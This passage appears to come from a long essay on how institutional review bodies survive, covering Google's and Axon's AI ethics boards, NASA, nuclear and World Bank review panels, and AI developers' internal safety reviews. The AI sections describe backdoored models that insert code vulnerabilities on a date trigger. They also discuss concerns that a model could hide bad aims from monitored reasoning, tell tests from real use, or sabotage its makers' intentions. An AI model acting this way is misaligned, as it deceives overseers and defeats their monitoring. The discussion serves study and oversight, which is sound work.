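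Within a week one member had declined the invitation, according to Time, and thousands of Google employees had signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The signers objected to her remarks about transgender people and to the foundation's scepticism about climate change. The choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, also revived a dispute among staff over military uses of AI, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. On 4 April, nine days after the launch, Google ended the council, saying it couldn't work as the company had wanted "in the current environment".

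This stated reason is plausible, because the council had hardly had time to say anything Google might dislike. Google's own dissenters brought it down with a petition, and they succeeded faster than almost anyone who has used a formal channel.

Whether the staff who objected to James were right depends on what the council was for. If it was meant to speak for people whom AI might harm, they would have distrusted it from the start, because many of them regarded her as hostile. If it was meant to bring Google opinions it didn't hear in its own offices, James was a reasonable choice, and a council that nobody objected to would have heard less disagreement. Google had not decided on the council's purpose before it published the names. It also chose the members itself and announced them all at once, so staff could object only afterwards. The company promised to find "different ways of getting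 outside opinions" and kept its internal reviews.

### Going ahead without the panel

Axon, the American company that makes the Taser stun gun, had an AI ethics board of about a dozen outside experts in technology, policing and law. The company listened to the board for some years, and in 2019 it followed the board's advice not to put facial recognition on its police body cameras.

In 2021 Axon asked its AI ethics board about a pilot that would give a few police departments drones armed with Tasers. A majority opposed it, and did so again when Axon asked in May 2022, according to WIRED's *Axon’s Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Within days Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, decided to announce that the company would develop Taser drones to stop such attacks. He proposed installing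 them in schools, as sprinklers are installed in case of fire.

Axon had never asked the board about schools. Members who learned of the announcement beforehand "pleaded with the company to pull back", according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), and many thought Axon was exploiting the tragedy. Smith went ahead with the announcement, then halted the plan on Sunday 5 June after several days of public criticism. Nine members resigned the next day. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had joined believing they could influence the company, and that for a time they had.

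Smith argued that the idea belonged in a public debate about school safety and that the drones might save lives. He may well have believed both, but neither was a reason to skip the board, which could have given its view in the week before the debate began. The board's chairman, the law professor Barry Friedman, said Smith was "jumping over the head of the board", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Smith replied that the members had left before the company could address their technical questions. Their questions about drones in schools were unanswered only because he had not consulted them.

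The members gave their reasons in writing on the day they left, so the cause is clear in this case. What their resignations achieved is less clear, because Smith had already halted the plan under pressure from the press and from the board, which had criticised him publicly within hours. The members had other careers, so they risked little by leaving and could object more freely than an employee could. But those who left also gave up their say in later decisions. Axon later appointed a new advisory body, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that by September 2023 the company had also bought a maker of military drones.

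## What the lasting forums had in common

Axon could ignore its ethics board and later replace it because nobody outside the company had a say in whether the board existed. Three older review bodies have been harder to get rid of. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has reviewed American nuclear reactors under a 1957 law, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel has advised NASA since 1968, and the World Bank's Inspection Panel dates from 1993. Each has survived a serious dispute involving its host. Because their members are mostly outsiders, these bodies are better evidence of how a forum lasts than of how employees get their concerns heard.

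Their survival is also less secure than it looked a few years ago. In 2026 the nuclear regulator moved to cut back its committee, and the World Bank decided to merge its panel with two other bodies.

### NASA's safety panel

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel the year after a fire on the launch pad killed three Apollo astronauts. Under NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, the Administrator appoints up to nine members for six years each, and no more than four may work for NASA. The members choose their own chair. They report to both the Administrator and Congress, and must report urgent findings immediately. The public may inspect the panel's records.

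NASA controls most of the practical arrangements. It pays the panel's costs of about $725,000 a year, including two civil servants, one of whom calls every meeting and approves the agenda. The panel reviews the safety studies and plans that NASA refers to it, and the charter gives it no right to demand others. The charter expires after two years unless the Administrator renews it, and another version published by NASA lets the Administrator end it sooner. Even then, the law would require the Administrator to maintain a panel.

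That duty mattered in 2003. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia criticised the panel as ineffective, and in September all nine members resigned. If the panel had existed only because NASA wanted it, it could easily have ended there. NASA appointed new members instead. The panel's legal duties now include checking whether NASA has followed the Columbia board's recommendations on returning the shuttle to flight.

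Under an older NASA charter, the panel advised only the Administrator, who appointed members for two years and could reappoint them for up to six years in total. Members who wanted to be reappointed had some reason to be agreeable. Members now serve six-year terms, which removes that reason, and the panel also reports directly to Congress, so the Administrator cannot keep its warnings to himself.

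NASA has closed other committees more easily. It ended several soon after President Trump returned to office in 2025, including one on astrophysics, according to *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (Riddle, 2026). NASA called this a restructuring and said it had merged several committees into one. The safety panel kept working, briefing Congress on Starliner in February 2026, and that October it was preparing a formal recommendation that NASA re-examine its plans for the Artemis IV Moon landing, according to *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026).

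### The reactor committee

The reactor committee gained its legal protection because its host withheld one of its reports. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, voluntarily consulted a committee of outside experts. In June 1956 the experts advised that there was not enough evidence to be sure that a new type of reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The commission withheld their report and issued a construction permit in August. Members of Congress were angry when they found out, and in 1957 Congress wrote the committee into law, required it to review applications to build and run power reactors, and made its reports public. The Detroit reactor partly melted down in 1966, injuring nobody.

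The NRC later inherited the committee and now funds it. The agency's five commissioners appoint its members for four-year terms. The committee reports directly to the commissioners, independently of the staff whose work it reviews, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. Most of its meetings are open, and anyone may ask to speak.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to reduce the committee's staff and functions to "the minimum necessary" under the law. A president cannot repeal the law, but he can tell the agency to do no more than it requires. The NRC published a rule to this effect on 17 November 2026, which The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes. The 1957 law allows up to 15 members but sets no minimum, so the rule sets a minimum of seven. The committee has had nine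 members for the past year.

Under the rule, the NRC no longer has to send the committee applications to renew reactor licences. The committee loses its three-yearly review of the agency's safety research, and its reviews no longer cover emergency preparedness outside the plant or physical security. The commissioners also no longer have to respond within 90 days when the committee recommends that they start work on a new regulation. They can still ask it to review anything, but they will choose the subjects.

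The NRC says it wants to concentrate expertise on new designs and important safety questions while meeting the order's licensing deadlines. This is a reasonable use of nine people's time, and Gregory Halnon, the committee's chair, supported the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). However, the rule saves less than $400,000 a year. New designs may deserve more attention than old plants, but licence renewals still matter because most of the reactors now running in America are decades old.

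The NRC adopted the rule through a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial changes. It will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December. The House has passed a bill that would write the order's limits on the committee into law, but the Senate has not yet voted.

The reactor committee might also find defenders in Congress. In September a letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the NRC to explain the reactor committee's part in 27 new sets of regulations and to provide staff non-concurrences. The reactor committee had reviewed the main licensing proposal over six months, partly in closed sessions with NRC staff, according to ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). The closed sessions may have allowed franker discussion, but outsiders could not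 follow the arguments.

### The World Bank's Inspection Panel

The World Bank's Inspection Panel hears complaints from communities that have been harmed, or may be harmed, by projects the bank funds. The bank created the panel after protests over dams on the Narmada river in India. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026), written by a campaigner who did his doctorate on the panel, the bank's managers and several member countries never fully accepted it.

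The bank's executive directors, who represent its member countries, set the panel up by resolution. They approve the loans but are not the managers whose work the panel investigates. The current resolution, World Bank (2025), provides for three members of different nationalities. The bank's president nominates them and the directors appoint them for a single five-year term. Only the directors can remove a member, and only for cause. Members may never work for the bank afterwards.

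The panel's members may interview any staff with relevant information and read all relevant records. Managers must respond to a complaint within 21 business days. If the panel recommends an investigation, the directors check a short list of technical conditions and then authorise it without judging the merits. After an investigation, managers have six weeks to propose a plan of action.

The panel also works under strict limits. Its members need the borrowing government's consent to investigate in its country, and they should decline media contact while a case is open. They report whether the bank broke its own policies but, unlike their counterparts at similar banks, do not recommend remedies. The panel had received 186 complaints by May 2026, according to Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026).

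The best-known dispute concerned a $160 million loan to China, part of which would have moved 58,000 farmers onto land that Tibetans claim. The directors approved the loan in 1999 but held back the $40 million for resettlement until the panel had investigated. The panel's report was reportedly very critical. Managers still planned to recommend that the directors keep the resettlement scheme, according to an account on Global Policy Forum's website, and the public would see the report only after the directors had decided.

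In June 2000 someone leaked the report to the Financial Times. Fifty-three parliamentarians from several countries wrote to the World Bank's president, and the bank invited campaigners and reporters in to read the report, according to Probe International (2000), a Canadian group that opposed the scheme. At the directors' meeting in July, Terrie O'Leary argued that people affected by projects needed somewhere to seek correction (*Statement read by Terrie O'Leary, World Bank Executive Director for Canada*, 2000). China then withdrew its request for the money and said it would pay for the resettlement itself.

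The panel's report kept the bank out of the scheme but did not protect the Tibetans from it. That result depended on the panel's access to the bank's records and on directors who did not answer to the managers. The leak probably helped too, but it was outside the panel's rules.

In 2020, after a two-year standoff, the World Bank's directors placed its Inspection Panel in a larger office under a new secretary (Devex, *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff*). They abolished the secretary's post in January 2025 to make the panel more independent. In June 2026 they voted to merge the panel with the bank's mediation service and the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the group's private-sector lending. The bank promises that the new body will report to the directors and that the existing bodies will continue under their own rules for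 now (World Bank, 2026).

The World Bank task force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) found no crisis in any of the three bodies. It argued for merging them mainly because the bank was already combining its public and private-sector staff and complainants found several routes confusing. Cost is a weaker argument. The panel had a budget of $5.36 million and ten open cases, or about $540,000 a case, against roughly $330,000 at the ombudsman. The task force warned against dividing budgets by cases in this way, because the bodies' cases and duties differ.

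The bank's reorganisation would be just as good a reason for the merger if the panel had never criticised anyone. But managers had challenged some of the panel's recent decisions to accept complaints, and that year the directors overruled the ombudsman, which TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026) called unprecedented. The directors also approved the merger before publishing the task force's final report. None of this shows that they meant to weaken the panel, but whoever writes the new body's rules could do so.

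### Survivors and closed forums compared

The table sets the three survivors beside the closed or weakened forums already described.

| Body | Who could close it | Remit | Outside audience | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's safety panel | Congress | Safety at NASA | Congress and the public | Still active |
| Reactor committee | Congress | Reactor safety | Congress, open meetings | Active, but the NRC is cutting its role |
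| Inspection Panel | The bank's directors | Whether the bank followed its policies | Complainants, campaigners, governments | Active, awaiting merger |
| President's Science Advisory Committee | The president | Science and technology | None by right, but members testified | Abolished in 1973 |
| Office of Net Assessment | The defence secretary | Long-term military competition | Little | Disbanded in 2025 |
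| Arthur Andersen's standards group | The firm | Accounting rules | None | Lost a critic in 2001, ended with the firm |
| DeepMind Health's panel | DeepMind | One health division | Readers of its annual reports | Closed after the 2018 transfer to Google |
| Google's AI council | Google | AI across the company | Staff and press, from the start | Cancelled after nine days in 2019 |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Policing technology | The public | Nine members resigned in 2022 |

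In the table, the surviving forums differ most clearly from the rest in who could close them. The managers under review could close every forum except the three that survived. A statute can provide this protection, but the Inspection Panel is protected only by a resolution, passed by people whom the managers it reviews cannot overrule.

Legal protection covers only what the law specifies. The 1957 act gave the reactor committee a maximum size and a list of duties, and the NRC is now treating that list as the limit of the committee's work. Members can be more vulnerable than the body they serve on. Congress created the National Science Board in 1950 to oversee the National Science Foundation, and its members serve staggered six-year terms. The law still provides for a board, but in April 2026 the White House dismissed all 22 members by email, a week before they were due to meet, according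 to AP's *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (2026).

Fixed terms offer little protection if someone can end them early. President Nixon's science advisers had four-year terms and still lost their posts. The Inspection Panel's members are better protected because the directors can remove them only for cause.

An outside audience helps a forum have an effect, but it is less clear that it helps the forum last. Congress rescued the reactor committee after learning of the hidden report, and public pressure helped the Inspection Panel over China. But Richard Garwin's testimony against the supersonic plane probably shortened the life of Nixon's committee, and DeepMind's review panel closed despite publishing a report every year. Publicity seems to protect a forum when the audience can overrule the host, and otherwise it may only annoy the host.

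A forum with a narrow technical remit is harder to accuse of playing politics. But Andersen's group had one of the narrowest remits in the table, and a client still got its critic removed. Narrowing the remit can also be a way to weaken a forum, as the reactor committee is finding.

No body in the table had money of its own, and the three survivors all depended on their hosts for funds. Separate money therefore cannot explain why they lasted, though it could still matter elsewhere. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and the office closed, though the law that created it remained in force. The survivors cost little to run, and the Inspection Panel has often spent 10 to 15 per cent less than its budget.

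Usefulness to the host is the hardest condition to test, because almost any forum that survives will look useful afterwards. The World Bank's task force wrote that complaint bodies support the bank's reputation and help to justify its legal immunities, which largely shield it from lawsuits. That gives the bank a reason to keep some such body, though a weak one might serve this purpose nearly as well. A forum can also stop being useful to its host, as Nixon's advisers did when he disagreed with them.

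### Famous cases and a larger sample

Nine forums are too few to settle which of the six conditions matters. A forum either meets each condition or doesn't, which gives 64 possible combinations, so most have no example. The survivors are also well known because they survived or quarrelled, and the closed forums because they ended in a scandal or a public row. A quiet committee that did good work for ten years and then stopped meeting would be in neither group.

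The lasting forums may also have survived because they were mild, as Meyer and Rowan's argument would lead one to expect. Suppose 100 outspoken forums each had a 5 per cent chance of closing every year, and 100 mild ones a 1 per cent chance. After 50 years, about 8 outspoken forums and 61 mild ones would remain (100 × 0.95⁵⁰ and 100 × 0.99⁵⁰), so nearly nine survivors in ten would be mild. Some of the evidence fits this. NASA's panel at first commended the agency's handling of Starliner, the Inspection Panel cannot propose remedies, and the chair of the reactor committee welcomed the cut to its role. The hidden report of 1956 and the China case do not fit.

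Research on US government agencies offers a larger sample. David Lewis followed the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 from their beginnings and found that roughly six in ten had closed. Agencies were at greater risk when their political opponents came to power, and those whose design insulated them from the president lasted longer. In the 1970s the political scientist Herbert Kaufman had found a much higher survival rate, with 148 of 175 government organisations that existed in 1923 still there in 1973. But his method overstates survival because it misses any organisation that opened and closed between those dates.

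This supports the pattern in the table, with some reservations. Lewis studied agencies that administer programmes. Those agencies have clients and staff to defend them, whereas a review body mostly has critics. Supporters may also give an agency more insulation because they already have the votes to keep it alive, so political strength would explain both its design and its long life.

The Trump administration had terminated or suspended more than 100 advisory committees by July 2026, according to Riddle, and the White House called those it ended "redundant, unnecessary or ineffective". That total does not separate committees required by law from those that agencies chose to set up, so it cannot show how much a legal requirement protected a committee. It also does not show which committees had been critical. Juan Meza, a mathematician who has served on several, recalled one that came under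 a lot of pressure when it advised the Department of Energy against a large purchase of supercomputers. A count of closures would miss a committee that gave in to such pressure and stayed open.

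## Safety review bodies inside AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models have set up their own review bodies, mostly since 2023. Three have published enough about theirs for us to judge them: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Most of these bodies would be grouped with the forums that closed in the last section's table, because the managers whose decisions they review could also abolish them.

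Access to information matters even more here than at a nuclear regulator. Outsiders can measure the ground under a power station, but only the developer knows how it trained a model, what the model did in tests and how its own staff use it. Developers publish some of this information in *risk reports*, which assess the catastrophic risks from their models. Much of the reviewers' work is checking these reports.

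### Anthropic's stress-testing team

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, started its Alignment Stress-Testing team in early 2024. Alignment is the work of getting an AI model to pursue the aims its makers intend, and the team looks for ways Anthropic's methods could fail. The team also got a formal role that October, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. The company promised to ask internal teams for criticism of each report on a new model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk he gave that month, Hubinger called his team a "second line of defense" behind the people who test the models and build the safeguards.

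The team also trains models to misbehave, much as biologists breed mice with a disease, and studies whether the fault can be corrected. In one study, its models inserted vulnerabilities into computer code when the prompt gave the date as the following year, and training them to be helpful and honest did not remove the behavior. Hubinger thinks such models can be used to test arguments that an AI system is safe, and as evidence for pausing if nobody can make a convincing argument. Like NASA's Engineering and Safety Center, the team can bring its own data to a dispute but has no power to halt work.

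Other people can take concerns to the team informally. Hubinger told his audience that he was the person to contact about Anthropic's safety practices. He also asked the public what Anthropic should do differently, in *evhub's shortform* on the forum LessWrong. He promised to read every response but expected not to reply, to avoid revealing anything private. Outsiders can therefore make suggestions, but they have no right to an answer and cannot tell whether a suggestion had any effect.

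The team has good access. When Anthropic blacked out parts of its February 2026 report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, the team and technical staff generally could still read them. Anthropic gave the team the same access for its later report on a model called Mythos Preview. The team's position is less secure, because Anthropic's current rules require the company to seek internal criticism of its risk reports but do not mention the team. Anthropic could therefore give the job to someone else without changing the rules.

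### Two reviews of one report

In 2025 Anthropic tested its review process on a low-stakes report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the risk that the model Claude Opus 4 would act against its makers' intentions in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk very low but not negligible. Opus 4 had been on sale since May, and Anthropic's rules did not yet require such a report, so the reviewers had no release to block. Anthropic (2025) called the review a pilot of "a potential future accountability process".

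The stress-testing team wrote one review, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote the other. Anthropic published both with the report on 28 October.

The stress-testing team had all the information that the report's authors had. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the team checked the report's facts, analysed many of the results itself and wrote a critique. It disputed some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

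METR agreed too. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates each objection by whether it would change the conclusion, and none would. METR considered three of them significant:

- The model might pursue bad aims without mentioning them in the written reasoning that Anthropic monitors.
- The model might behave well in Anthropic's assessments partly because it could tell a test from real use.
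- The authors had not explained how they decided that some kinds of sabotage were too complex for the model.

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic accepted many of METR's points. An earlier draft of METR's review had 23 objections, six of them significant. The published version has 12, some of them new, so METR removed at least 11 and probably more. Bowman and colleagues did not endorse every remaining concern. They thought more time might have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

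METR once sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, which could teach it to hide them. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. The report's authors and the stress-testing team had far better access to the company's files than METR did, but Anthropic made this check only after METR asked.

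METR could not verify everything it was told. It asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but had completed only one interview by publication. That employee's account broadly matched the company's. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* welcomes the interview as a way to calm fears that developers lie about their safety testing, but one interview offers only limited reassurance. METR also could not check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Anthropic read the review before publication under a confidentiality agreement and asked for no changes.

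The two verdicts are also not fully independent, because METR received a draft of the stress-testing team's review soon after starting work in August. A reviewer who has read another reviewer's opinion is more likely to agree with it, so the agreement between METR and the team is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their verdicts separately.

METR has since made it easier to see what its reviews change. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) published one review of the version it received on 11 February and another of the revised version of 3 March, and advised readers to use the earlier one. In 2025, the objections Anthropic had dealt with appeared only as a count in a footnote. With both reviews public, readers can compare Anthropic's original report with the version revised after criticism. The stress-testing team's draft still went to the outside reviewers, according to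 METR (2026).

METR also reviewed the section on the dangers of AI automating AI research in another Anthropic report from February 2026, which covered all of the company's models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) finds no fault with how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but adds that AI might speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which could be dangerous too. METR wanted Anthropic's staff surveys on AI use to have more respondents and a finer range of answers. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

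By August Anthropic had become less confident about its models in general. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and decided that "low" would have been the right rating in February. Claude reviewed the August report and shared one of Mowshowitz's worries, that a company which knows what its tests measure will tend to train towards them. Claude has no career to protect, but Anthropic had trained it and the report was about Claude models.

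### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires a risk report every three to six months. Staff specialists draft it, then Anthropic collects internal criticism and usually asks trusted outsiders for criticism too. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They must then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that can appoint board members.

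The critics' own words therefore reach people above the chief executive even if he rejects them. Several of NASA's Starliner engineers complained that managers had filtered out what they said, and this rule makes such filtering harder. The table shows how much each party can decide.

| Decision | Who makes it | The Trust's part |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an ordinary risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Hears afterwards |
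| Approving a report that relies heavily on what rivals are doing | Board and Trust | Must approve |
| Requiring an outside review | Trust, or automatic in some cases | Can require one at any time |
| Choosing the outside reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting the board | Must approve |
| Changing the policy | Board, when the chief executive and the officer propose it | Gives advice |

In the second row, the Trust can block Anthropic from going ahead with a risky model when Anthropic's argument is that other companies' models already create most of the danger. Nearly any developer in a race could say this, so it makes sense to require the consent of people who do not profit from the answer. But the rule applies only if the argument plays a "major role" in the decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, and is also one of the two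 people who approve ordinary reports.

The policy requires an outside review if a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic stated in a securities filing in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, so its next report with that much left out will need an outside review even if the Trust does not ask for one. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not yet asked for a review by August, and he thought it should next time. The Trust had been able to request one for only about four months, as Anthropic (2026) dates the change to 29 April.

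Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come late. A risk report describes models already in use up to 30 days before it comes out. Reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments may arrive more than five weeks after the board has the report. Anthropic says it will try to have the reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

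Anthropic runs a quicker internal check before its staff start using a new model. For Model 2, as the August report called it, the check was mostly discussions among the main people involved, and much of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. Mowshowitz argues that the main review should come before internal use, because that may be the most dangerous stage. He admits this would be slow and expensive. As a compromise, Anthropic started using Model 2 only where it had better controls.

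Reviewers also lost some indirect power in February 2026. The earlier policy required Anthropic to stop training if a model crossed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, so an internal critic who could show both had in effect made the case for a pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge, partly because it saw no sense in binding itself while competitors moved ahead. The new policy commits Anthropic to delay in narrower circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its rivals and cannot make a strong argument that its model is safe.

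*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about constraints than to retain promises it will not fulfil. That is reasonable, but a critic can at least point to a broken promise. Under the new policy, the critic has to persuade two executives that the benefits do not justify the risk.

The Trust is better protected than the stress-testing team, but not fully protected. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Such a majority is harder to get than a decision by the chief executive, but shareholders also stand to gain most from faster releases.

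### Who may read the whole report

Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had ordinary security clearance. It now promises to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with as few cuts as possible. Anthropic said some information might be both important to the risk assessment and so sensitive that fewer people should see it, especially as the company grows.

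Leaks and spies are real risks for an AI developer, as they were for Los Alamos, but the policy also relies on employees to notice when the public version of a report leaves out too much. Only someone who has read the full text can do that. Anyone who hasn't is in the same position as the panel that saw only Tarrant's summary sheet. Anthropic itself says the missing passages may be material to the risk.

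Two hundred readers may still be plenty. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance of spotting a particular flaw and speaking up, the chance that at least one would do so is 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). For a flaw that only a rare specialist would notice, with a chance of 0.1 per cent per reader, it falls to 18 per cent, and about 2,000 readers would be needed to raise it to 86 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that who the readers are matters more than how many there are. Anthropic's policy does not specify how the company will choose its readers. If the 200 are mostly the report's authors and their managers, the company will lose much of the benefit of internal readers.

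### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's main review body is its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group approves written accounts of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group also recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

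The advisory group's members are leaders, so they should know what is going on and get meetings easily. But they also have launches to worry about, and they work for the people they advise. Anthropic's stress-testing team is less senior, but its main job is to find fault.

Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches one of the highest danger levels, which the company calls "critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. Reviewers who could show that a model had reached that level could cite a rule requiring a halt, an ability that Anthropic's reviewers mostly lost in February. But when OpenAI announced the framework, it said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards.

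OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, also requires it to write down its reasons for accepting a risk, including the conditions under which those reasons might stop being valid. Recommendations from the advisory group and outside experts inform this justification "as available and appropriate". This is weaker than a duty to reply, since OpenAI has to explain why it went ahead but not why it rejected particular advice. However, OpenAI cannot quietly drop the group from the framework, because California's law requires developers to publish and justify any important change to such a document.

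OpenAI's board committee has the best protection of any body described here. OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, after the chief executive, Sam Altman, left it, and announced that it could delay a release. In October 2025 the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, set conditions for letting the company restructure. One was that the committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could halt a release even if the model met OpenAI's safety thresholds. The committee's powers no longer depend only on OpenAI's goodwill, because an outside official has a say in them, as Congress does with NASA's safety panel.

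A model can cause trouble before its release, while staff are using it. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it would require one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It also introduced *safety cases*, written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. These reviews are better timed than Anthropic's risk reports, which mostly describe models already in use. The rules are only weeks old, so there is little record to judge them by.

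### OpenAI's closed teams

OpenAI has closed several teams concerned with safety. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

That October OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, was leaving because he wanted to publish more freely. In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had also broken up its Mission Alignment team, formed in 2024 to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation.

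None of these teams had a vote on releases, so the formal review process looked much the same after each closure. The stated reasons for the closures are believable, since companies often reassign a team when its head leaves. The evidence that disagreement played a part is strongest for the Superalignment team, because Leike said publicly that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time.

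The departures probably weakened the review process indirectly. A review group depends on other staff to bring it unwelcome results, and the researchers who left were among the most likely to do so. Leike joined Anthropic, the kind of exit by a committed critic that Hirschman described.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind described two internal councils in an April 2025 article on its approach to very capable AI. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer and the senior director of responsibility, checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's published AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of very capable AI and recommends safety measures.

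Under the February 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan if tests suggest that a model is close to a dangerous level of ability. A governance body must then review and approve the plan. The framework names the two councils and a Google-wide compliance council as examples of such bodies.

On paper, the councils have more power than OpenAI's advisory group, which can only recommend safeguards. But they are only examples of reviewing bodies, so the company can choose which body reviews a plan. Their chairs are also senior executives who share responsibility for the company's success. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the councils are, since neither document gives an example of a plan that a council turned down. DeepMind's former health panel had much less power, but it published its criticism every year.

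### Whether reviewers can question the strategy

Reviewers can check every figure in a risk report without asking whether the company should build the model at all. A commenter on Hubinger's post thought it plausible that the stress-testing team would not challenge the core beliefs behind Anthropic's strategy. The team's study of hidden misbehaviour had shown that standard training might not remove it, but this fitted Anthropic's plans because the company was already investing heavily in other methods. The commenter thought Anthropic acted as if there were only a very small chance, perhaps 3 per cent, that its models were scheming against their makers. Evidence that seriously challenged this belief might change the company's whole approach. Janis described a similar limit in President Johnson's circle, which welcomed doubters who did not question its basic assumptions.

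The same commenter praised the team's work, and the criticism was a prediction, not a report of something that had happened. Hubinger described the job broadly, writing that the team should identify anywhere that Anthropic might be making a mistake on safety, which on its face includes strategy. He also allowed for the reply that Anthropic should shut down, but said he had heard it before and would not find it very useful. Some people still argued for drastic steps, such as calling on governments to stop the development of human-level AI, or preparing a detailed public plan for a long pause.

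An internal team seems able to do little with the shutdown argument. If it repeated the argument in every review, Anthropic's leaders would learn to skip that page, much as Israeli officers may have learned to discount their review unit. But an objection that the leaders have heard many times may still be right. Whether Anthropic should exist is probably a question for its board, the Trust and governments. The team could, however, test the belief that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to be scheming, because that is a factual claim.

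Anthropic's new policy brings strategy into the documents that reviewers read. In each risk report, the company must now explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and relies on comparisons with its rivals, it must also set out what it gains by continuing to advance AI. An internal critic can now criticise these arguments as part of her ordinary work, and her criticism will reach the board and the Trust.

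A dissenter may find that the rules change after she has made her case. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, an AI developer would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May. Under the July wording, the company would not count the research threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it by as much. Anthropic said the research threshold was meant to mark the start of runaway improvement and had proved hard to define.

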